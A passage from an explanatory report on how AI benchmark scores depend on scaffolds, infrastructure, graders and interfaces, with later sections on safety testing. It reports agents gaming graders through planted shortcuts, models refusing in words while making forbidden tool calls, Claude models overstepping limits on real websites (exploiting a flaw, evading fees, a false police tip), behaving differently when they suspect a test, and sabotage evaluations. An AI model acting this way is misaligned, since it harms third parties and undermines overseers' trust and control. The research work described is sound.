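where *μ* belongs to the model, *γ* to the scaffold and *δ* to the particular pair. A scaffold that raises every model's ability equally has a high *γ*. If it helps one model more than the others, that pair has a high *δ*. Statistical software estimates how much each of the three varies from agent to agent, and each one's share is its variance divided by the total.

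| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds were run with only one model. Suppose a model and a scaffold were run only with each other, and the agent's ability is 2 units above average. The results would look the same whether the model was 2 units better than average and the scaffold was average, or the other way round. The software therefore has to divide the 2 units by assumption. It divides them in proportion to the overall variances, giving about 1.06 to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the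 pair.

Bulut therefore removed every run whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, and repeated this until no such runs were left. The remaining 35 runs cover 10 models and 10 scaffolds. With so few runs, the shares are very uncertain. The 95% intervals are 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the pair. The scaffold's interval includes the 38% from the full data, so the two splits don't clearly contradict each other.

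The scaffold's share fell from 38% to 14% mainly because the 10 remaining models differed much more in ability, which raised the model variance from 1.66 to 5.11. The estimated scaffold variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share would have been about 30%. Scaffolds can still have a large effect at a 14% share. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise an agent's chance of success on a task from 50% to about 72%.

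The Terminal-Bench 2.0 results are firmer because more than half of the models appear in several scaffolds and most runs include five attempts at each task. The interval for the scaffold's share is 4% to 14%. Bulut also estimated each model's ability from its runs in other scaffolds and compared it with the model's ability in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. The correlation across 25 models was 0.95.

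Researchers also disagree about how much the particular pairing of model and scaffold matters. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) modelled ability as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part, with no term for the pair, and predicted the results of new combinations well. Bulut's tests reject the purely additive version on both benchmarks, but the departure is small. The term for that departure, *δ*, includes chance variation and unrecorded differences, such as the scaffold's version, as well as true interaction. Ge and colleagues warn that simple addition may stop working as developers train more models together with their own scaffolds.

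Bulut tested how well success rates could be predicted for new combinations of a model and a scaffold that had each appeared separately in the data. On SWE-bench Verified, the full analysis was off by 7.4 points on average and an average of the same model's other runs was off by 7.2, so knowing the scaffold didn't help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, knowing the scaffold helped a little and reduced the average error from 4.9 points to 4.1. These results aren't causal evidence, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together and a team with a strong model may also build a good scaffold.

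### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which systems the researchers compared. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) attributes only 1.5% of the explained variance in scientific tasks to the scaffold and 41.4% to the model's reasoning ability. The study used just two scaffolds, both fairly simple, and three models as far apart as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhang and colleagues compared very unequal scaffolds and nearly equal models. Both results can be correct for the systems tested, but neither gives a share that could be applied to another leaderboard.

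Adapters and context limits can produce much larger gaps than ordinary differences between scaffolds. A change of adapter raised OpenClaw's score by 52 points. History management made a large difference when the context window was narrow but little when it was wide. An evaluator who finds a gap of 20 points or more should first check for patches that didn't apply, tool requests that the scaffold couldn't parse, and runs that exceeded the context window.

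Weaker models often depend more on the scaffold. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15 points and GPT-5's by up to 11. The weakest model in Zheng and colleagues' results also had the widest range of scores across scaffolds. But GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had equal ranges in those results, even though DeepSeek's average was 8 points higher. Strong models may also look less sensitive because they have little room to improve. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored between 93% and 95% in all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds on the larger task set.

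Finally, scaffold effects look larger and more consistent than they are when each agent is run only once. A 5-point gap between single runs on 50 tasks is almost no evidence of a real difference. The 34-point gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are far too large to be noise. For a capable model in a well-connected coding scaffold with enough context, the best current guess is that switching to another good scaffold changes the score by a few points. Some combinations of model and scaffold can differ by much more, and nobody can yet reliably predict which ones.

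### Fixed, crossed and best-scaffold designs

An evaluator who wants to compare models can handle the scaffold in three ways.

| Design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed scaffold | How the models compare in that scaffold | The scaffold may suit some models better |
| A full grid | The effects of model, scaffold and interaction | The number of runs multiplies |
| Each model's best scaffold | What each model can do with good support | It rewards luck and extra tuning |

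A fixed scaffold is usually enough to rank models broadly, and the correlation of 0.95 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 suggests that the ranking mostly carries over to other scaffolds. But a high correlation across models of very different strength is weak evidence for the order of two models 2 points apart, which could easily change in another scaffold.

A full grid runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues regard two models in two scaffolds as the minimum. Without reruns, each combination has only one score, so the interaction between model and scaffold can't be separated from chance. The number of attempts grows quickly. Zheng and colleagues' comparison ran three models in seven scaffolds three times on 350 tasks, which took 22,050 attempts.

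Bulut proposes a compromise that needs fewer runs, in which every new model runs in one reference scaffold and a few strong models run in every new scaffold. This gives enough overlap to estimate the effects of both model and scaffold. Bulut also shows that 25 tasks, chosen one at a time to match the agent's estimated ability, can predict its success rate on the full benchmark with an average error of 3.2 points. That is accurate enough to place a new agent roughly on a leaderboard, but not to distinguish scaffolds that differ by a few points.

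Testing each model in its best scaffold is useful for finding out the most that current systems can do, such as whether any available agent can complete a dangerous task. The comparison is fair only if similar effort goes into each model. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the benchmark. An example is the scaffold missing from the table of Zheng and colleagues' results, a version of GenericAgent that a program revised using feedback from the same tasks that later tested it. GenericAgent's score with Qwen 3.6-flash rose from 38.5% to 45.1% after the revision, but Zheng and colleagues caution against comparing the higher score with the others.

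Picking the highest of several scores also overstates performance, even without any tuning. If a model is equally good in three scaffolds and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high on average. As with prompts, choosing the scaffold on separate tasks avoids this bias.

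## Computers, model providers and graders behind a score

Two evaluators can run the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks and still get different scores. Their agents may work on computers with different amounts of memory, different companies may run the model for them, and their graders may accept different results.

### Memory limits for agents

A computer runs a model by doing arithmetic, so a slower computer gives the same answer to the technetium question, only later. Hardware can still have a small effect because machines can round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change the next token. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of agents, duplicate runs on one machine matched token for token, while duplicates on machines with different graphics drivers diverged. Such changes can make an answer better or worse, so their effects on the score should largely cancel out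 over a long test.

An agent also needs a computer on which to install and run programs, and these steps can fail if memory runs out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, measured the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had treated the recommendation as a strict maximum and stopped any task that exceeded it, even briefly. The company then ran one Claude model in one scaffold under six settings, from the strict maximum to no limit.

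Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict maximum to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Over the whole range, the success rate rose by 6 points. It barely changed up to three times the recommendation, because most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway. From there to no limit, errors fell by 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, so even if every avoided crash became a success, about 2 points must have come from something else. The extra memory let the agent try new approaches, such as installing large packages or running memory-heavy tests.

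In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some agents start by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages. If the memory limit is tight, this uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with what is already installed. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use little memory, while a generous one favours agents that make good use of tools that need a lot of it.

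The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises benchmark developers to specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher maximum. It also suggests scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

### The software and company that run the model

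Evaluators of open models usually run them with ready-made serving software or pay a company, called a provider, to run them. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared six serving programs using the same weights, prompts and graphics processor. Scores on GSM8K differed by less than 0.1 points for Qwen3 30B but ranged from 61.9% to 78.5% for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B.

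Hidden defaults in Ollama, the program with the lowest score, explain much of that 16.6-point gap. Ollama makes tokens less probable once they have appeared, which can harm a long calculation that has to repeat the same numbers. Turning this off raised the score by 11.7 points. In a separate test, removing an extra marker that Ollama put before the prompt raised it by 7.4 points. The gaps between programs were about as large on a different graphics processor, so Pape and colleagues attribute them to the software rather than the chip.

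Serving software can also keep a model's tool requests from reaching the scaffold. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, found that Ollama rejected requests to Phi-3 and Gemma-3 that included tools before either model ran. Their scaffold didn't record these rejections as errors, so a careless analyst would have reported a valid tool call rate of 0% for both models. In *AGIBenchmark*, one model's runs often ended early because Ollama couldn't parse its tool requests, and these runs counted as model failures under the benchmark's fixed rules.

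An evaluator who runs a model through a provider can't inspect the provider's software. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs. Some providers refused requests because Epoch had sent too many, and some returned empty or cut-off replies. Others capped the output at fewer tokens than they advertised. Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the effort setting from the service that passed requests to it, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. Providers had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with established models.

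Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong. This is reasonable for comparing providers, since a user would run into the same failures. For its published model scores, Epoch AI normally makes sure that no request errors remain.

A provider may also run a quantized copy of a model to save money. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, tested 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B and found scores on AIME 2025 from 41.5% to 51.0%. The six services with lower-precision copies averaged 9 points below the 13 with full-precision ones. (The paper's abstract gives the largest gap as 12.5 points, which doesn't match the 9.5 in its own table.)

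An evaluator can check a provider by first trying to reproduce a known score. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a set of tests that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, made for this purpose. Moonshot had investigated complaints about low scores and traced many to wrong sampling settings, such as temperature. It also found widespread differences between its service and other providers' services. The tests include AIME 2025 because it elicits long responses, which can expose faults that don't show up in short ones.

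### Reasoning lost between an agent's steps

A programming interface can affect an agent's score by changing what the model receives at each step. Epoch AI cites a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between the developer MiniMax's own interface and OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions. MiniMax (2025) explains that its M2 model reasons between tool calls and works best when it gets its earlier reasoning back, but Chat Completions has no way to return it.

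Suppose a model works out that a customer's ticket can't be refunded but can be exchanged, and then looks up other flights. If the software drops the model's reasoning, the model receives the list of flights at the next step but not its conclusion about the ticket. It has to work that out again and may get it wrong.

M2 scored 87 on Tau², a successor to tau-bench, when it was given its earlier reasoning and 64 when it wasn't. The difference was 12.6 points on BrowseComp but only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. A coding agent can reread its edits and test results, which may make the lost reasoning easier to reconstruct.

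MiniMax has since added a field for reasoning to its own version of the OpenAI-style interface, so an evaluator can use either kind of interface as long as the scaffold sends the reasoning back. Some developers now require scaffolds to send it back. According to Xiaomi MiMo's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products*, Xiaomi's service returns an error if an agent's request leaves out reasoning from earlier steps with tool calls.

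### Choosing a grader and checking it

The right grader depends on what the system produces, and each kind of grader makes its own mistakes.

| Output | Grader | Main error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short answer | Exact match | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form | Read a sample of rejected replies |
| Code | Hidden software tests | Rejects valid code or accepts incomplete code | Run the tests on known solutions and have engineers audit them |
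| Open-ended text | A second model as judge | Favours a response for its position, or disagrees with people | Swap the order and compare with human verdicts |
| A conversation | A simulated user, with a check of the result | Behaves more helpfully than real users | Repeat the tasks with people |
| Work for professional use | Human review | Reviewers apply different standards | Include work that others have already accepted |

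OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains how hidden tests grade a repair. One set of tests fails on the original code and must pass after the repair. Another set already passes and must still pass afterward, to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. For the version-sorting fault, a test in the first set might check that 1.10 comes after 1.9. The tests would be too strict if they also required a function name that isn't in the bug report, and too weak if they accepted a repair that still misplaced 1.10.2.

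Both problems are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

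The best score on those tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests or copied solutions could explain these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

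### Tests compared with human reviewers

A project may reject code that passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. To measure the reviewers' inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of these.

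METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. Maintainers rejected some changes for the style or quality of the code, and others because the repair didn't work or broke something else. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and they might have fixed many of these problems if asked. The newest model studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

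OpenAI's and METR's findings on how often tests reject good code differ widely but may not conflict, because the two groups looked for different things. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* found tests that would reject some correct solution in at least 59.4% of the problems it audited. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are more likely. METR looked for agents' repairs that the tests had wrongly rejected, and found them for only 1 of 27 issues.

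### Models as judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, the best judges agreed with people about 85% of the time. Some agreement happens by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If two verdicts are equally common, *p*ₑ is 0.5, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues report a kappa of only about 0.48 for such judges. The further drop to 0.48 probably arises because the 85% figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. The judges do have difficulty with ties, and chance agreement does not explain the whole drop.

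Repeating a judgment is a poor check on a judge model, because a biased judge can still be consistent. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, but it preferred one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias. A judge can also be good at one kind of task and poor at another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct verdicts. An evaluator should therefore check a judge against human verdicts on the same kind of task.

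### Simulated users

Tau-bench uses a second model to simulate the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such simulators with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The simulators were generally too cooperative. They tended to give all the necessary details at once and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also rated the conversations more highly than people did.

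*AppWorld-UL* (2026), another agent benchmark, reports a more positive result from a check in which researchers read 312 replies from a simulated user and judged only four to be wrong. But this check could miss the problem that Zhou and colleagues found, because a simulated user can be unusually helpful overall even if each reply is plausible. Changing the simulated user from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 also raised the same agent's score on one measure of task completion from 39.2% to 44.5%.

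Tau-bench's final check compares the database with one expected result, so it can reject another solution that would have satisfied the customer.

### A correct result and a finished run

An agent can produce a correct result without finishing its run. In Arjmandi's study, the agent had already produced a passing repair in 22 of the 81 runs that reached the 20-minute limit. These 22 repairs were a small share of the study's 380 passes, but they included 5 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 14 passes.

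A programmer who checks the code after 20 minutes could use these repairs, but a company whose software waits for the agent to report that it has finished could not. The study's original plan was to count every timeout as a failure, which would have suited the company better. Reporting both scores avoids having to choose between the two ways of counting timeouts.

Some benchmarks require agents to end a run explicitly. *AGIBenchmark* marks an agent incomplete if it writes a final summary instead of calling the "finish" tool, even if everything it did was correct. It also reports why each run ended, so readers can separate these cases from real failures.

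The grader can also fail to finish. Before grading, Arjmandi checked that the tests passed a known solution, failed the original code and gave the same result when repeated. The first round of grading still produced 85 errors because a disk was full. Arjmandi cleared the disk and regraded the 114 suspect runs, after which no grader errors remained.

### Shortcuts that satisfy a grader

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. For example, it could give the sorting function a special rule that puts 1.10 after 1.9 but leaves other version numbers in the wrong order. It could also copy an answer found online.

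*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take a shortcut that researchers planted. Seven agents wrote programs to predict a value from a table of data, and they could check their score on a public test set as often as they liked. In one task, many rows shared a source, such as a user or device, and the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test set. Looking up a source's average in the training data gave a very good public score. The lookup failed on a hidden test set in which every source was new, but a program that had learned the real pattern still worked.

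Two model judges classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that did, the rate was 46.8%. Behavior also varied by task. Agents took the lookup shortcut in 82.5% of runs, but only 16.3% of runs ended with an inflated result on a task with purely random labels, where no honest method could beat guessing.

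Not all of this should be called cheating. Half of the runs had no warning against such shortcuts, and looking up a source's average is sensible if future data will come from the same sources. The other half had an explicit rule against exploiting overlap between the training and test data, so they are better evidence of cheating. The rate in those runs was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the rule. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while the rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro rose.

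The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third judge from a different developer gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. Comparing errors on the hidden and public test sets is a more direct check. On the two tasks with a real pattern to learn, runs classified as exploiting a shortcut had a typical prediction error about 1.0 higher on the hidden set, while the difference was only about 0.01 in the other runs. Evaluators of coding agents can make a similar comparison by keeping a second set of tests with different cases, such as 1.10.2, and looking for repairs that pass only the first set.

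## Safety tests in conversation and safety tests of actions

*BAITBENCH* measures what agents tend to do when a shortcut is available, whereas most benchmarks measure what a system can do. Safety evaluations need both. A government may want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon and whether it would help if asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the safety report it published with the model in October 2025, covers the model's potential for misuse in weapons production separately from its safeguards and its behavior as an autonomous agent.

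The interface affects tests of capability and tests of tendency differently. To measure a capability, an evaluator can keep changing the setup to get the best result. A tendency is how often a system does something in particular circumstances, including the interface, so if a model refuses a request in 90% of chats and 30% of agent runs, both figures may be correct.

### Refusals in capability tests

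Suppose a model refuses 40% of the questions on a test of hazardous biology and answers 80% of the rest correctly, for a score of 48%. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on how many of the refused questions it got right. The same refusals would raise its score on a safety benchmark. A developer who took the 48% as a measure of knowledge could badly underestimate what the model would reveal to someone who got around the refusals.

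Developers can avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to refuse less, or by switching off the safeguards around the released model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with the cyber safeguards of the general-release models disabled. With those safeguards on, a low score might only show that the safeguards worked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes disabling them as standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

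Switching off safeguards may not remove refusals the model learned in training. A capability report should therefore state whether the testers changed the weights, the surrounding filters or both.

### What a refusal rate means

Given a harmful request, a base model may produce an answer, more requests of the same kind, or text that resembles a refusal because its training text contained refusals. Its refusal rate mostly measures how likely such text is to follow that prompt.

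For a chat model, the refusal rate is the share of requests it declines in writing. A high rate on harmful requests is reassuring only if the rate on harmless ones is low, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. The grader also has to decide how to count a reply that opens with a warning and then gives the harmful answer.

An agent can refuse a request in its reply and still carry it out through a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which is unrelated to the multiple-choice study of almost the same name, gave six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in areas such as medicine, finance and law. The researchers checked each run for forbidden tool calls and, separately, for a refusal in the final reply. Every model had some runs with both a forbidden call and a refusal. There were 219 such runs even when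 the system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool.

In some of these runs, an agent may have opened protected records and then declined to pass them on. That is better than disclosing them, but in a hospital, opening them may already be a violation. The share of runs without a forbidden call also varied by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model, among system prompts that stressed caution, encouraged tool use or were neutral. Reports of an agent's safety score should therefore include its system prompt.

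### The same request in chat and with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and a version with tools. They used fixed rules to check each tool call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval. The last column of the table covers only the requests that the model had refused in chat.

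| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all requests | Unsafe tool call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the requests in chat, but when it had tools, it made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of those. Compared with a neutral prompt, a system prompt with safety reminders reduced this share for every model, but by very different amounts. It fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

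Command R has the lowest rates of unsafe calls, but it isn't clearly the safest model. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. An agent can look both safe and incapable because it rarely acts, so a safety test of actions should include harmless tasks.

The gap between chat and tool results in this study may be partly due to wording, because the tool versions named specific tools to use and the chat versions didn't. The last column also compares models on different sets of requests. For example, a model that refuses only the most blatant requests in chat is judged only on those.

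Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated some of these effects. They varied the instructions and tools around harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, without changing the requests. They tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

| Condition | Average refusal rate | Range across models |
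|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 92% | 73% to 100% |
| System prompt for an agent, but no tools | 94% | 81% to 99% |
| Tools available, but an instruction to reply in words | 69% | 40% to 85% |
| Tools available, and an instruction to use them | 53% | 10% to 79% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on refusals. Refusals fell when tools appeared in the prompt, even though the instructions still asked for a reply in words. Part of the drop came from a conflicting instruction in the agent's system prompt, which told the model to call a tool. When the researchers removed it, the average refusal rate in this condition was 77%, still well below the rate in chat.

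The size of the drop is less certain because the grader changed at the same step. A judge model classified the written replies in the first two conditions, and a program checked for harmful tool calls in the other two. Rodríguez and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, so reasoning models may behave differently in normal use.

These models still seem to detect harmful requests when they have tools. Rodríguez and colleagues could tell from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, but with tools the signal had to be stronger before the model refused. Gupta and colleagues found a related internal signal that was weaker with tools in four of their five models. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented some unsafe tool calls, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

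The problem also affects proprietary models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested open and proprietary models that process both images and text, and found that tool use made them refuse less often on three benchmarks. The original request seems to become less prominent as tool results accumulate, and repeating it before the final response partly restored refusals. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic also found kinds of misuse that were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions" when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

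### Asking a model about its own behavior

A questionnaire is an easier way to study a model's tendencies, but the model's answers may not match what it does. Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026). Earlier studies had used personality tests written for people, so any mismatch could have come from asking models about human traits. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about typical model behavior, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times.

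The answers were consistent and fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The models then replied to 20 ordinary user prompts that invited these behaviors. Three judge models rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample.

The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The ratings were noisy, but correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible. For guardedness, the trait closest to refusal, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

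With only 25 models, the estimates for single traits are imprecise, and the true correlation for guardedness could be weakly positive. Still, the average correlation is low enough that self-description is a poor substitute for observation. An evaluator who checked only against judge models could have concluded that the questionnaire worked. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at 0.18 with people's.

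The behavior in this study consisted of written replies. Predicting an agent's actions from a questionnaire also requires assuming that what a model writes reliably predicts what it does with tools, and the experiments on refusals give little reason to expect this.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes actions Claude models took on websites outside the company. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

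Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a message through a form for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The model was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit using forms in general. On a page about a killing, the model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the message as spam.

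A question-and-answer test would probably not have revealed this behavior. The model might well have answered no if asked whether it would send the police false information about a murder. Nobody asked it to deceive the police during the run, and Anthropic thinks it was only producing example content. The harm came from the combination of an open-ended task, a gap in the instructions, a real form and the ability to press "submit". An evaluator would have had to think of that combination to ask about it. An agent test on an offline copy of the page could have revealed the problem without involving the police.

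Anthropic attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping with a statistics project and used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query the agency's database without paying the fee. Persistence only appears when something blocks the task, so a single written question doesn't test for it.

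The report gives no basis for estimating how common such actions are. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Even an action test can miss rare behavior. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it.

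### When the model can tell that it is being tested

Testing a model's actions in a simulation is safer than testing them on the live web, but the model may notice the simulation. The tools may be suspiciously convenient, the results may look fake, or the user may behave unnaturally. In a 2025 study of models that blackmailed people or leaked secrets in simulated companies, Anthropic told Claude to decide before acting whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. Claude reached its own conclusion in each run, so this doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, but it suggests that an obvious test could make a model look safer than it is.

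In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish between cues from the task and cues from the environment. Their main test gave models chances to sabotage AI safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. One model simulated the user and the tool results, and the scaffold imitated Claude Code. They then compared three sets of records.

| Records | Task | Environment |
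|---|---|---|
| Real use of Claude Code at AISI | Ordinary work | Real |
| Summaries of those tasks, run again in the test scaffold | Ordinary work | Simulated |
| Sabotage test | Safety research with chances to sabotage it | Simulated |

The first two sets contain the same kinds of task, so a model that distinguishes them must be using cues from the environment. The last two sets share an environment, so a difference between them is probably due to the task.

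Most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing when they had to pick which of two records of ordinary work, one real and one simulated, came from a test. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All the real records came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model had produced the simulated records it judged, which could have given models other than Sonnet 4.5 an extra clue or misled them. When the researchers gave models a single record and asked whether it came from a test, models answered yes about equally often for real and simulated ordinary work, but much more often for the sabotage test. The simulated environment was therefore fairly convincing, and the remaining cues came mostly from the task.

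Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes a model suspect it is being tested. If the same tasks occur in deployment, the model should be equally suspicious there, so its test behavior would still be representative. This is reasonable for ordinary work, but outside the laboratory, models probably don't yet do many of the high-stakes tasks used in safety tests, so there may be no real records to compare with the test results.

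In the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the Opus 4.5 preview were 12.7% and 17.1%. These rates exclude any cases in which a model suspected a test but didn't mention it.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. A judge model flagged some attempts, but every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm. However, the two Claude 4.5 models often refused the research tasks, so they had no chance to sabotage those tasks. The researchers also caution that a model might wait to sabotage a task until it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

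The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a test, can cause harm directly. Anthropic describes four hacking exercises in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The belief that nothing was real can't fully explain what they did, because Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. In an AISI exercise that deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

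### Applying a safety score to another interface

A high refusal rate in chat is good evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests in similar chats, but chat refusal rates don't reliably predict even which models will refuse more often as agents. In the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B both refused about 94% of harmful requests in chat. When given tools and told to use them, Llama refused 10% and Gemma 78%.

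Testing actions instead of words helps only if the test covers the relevant behavior. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on its simulated blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip two months later. The two results are compatible because refraining from blackmail in a simulated company is weak evidence about how a model will fill in forms on the web.

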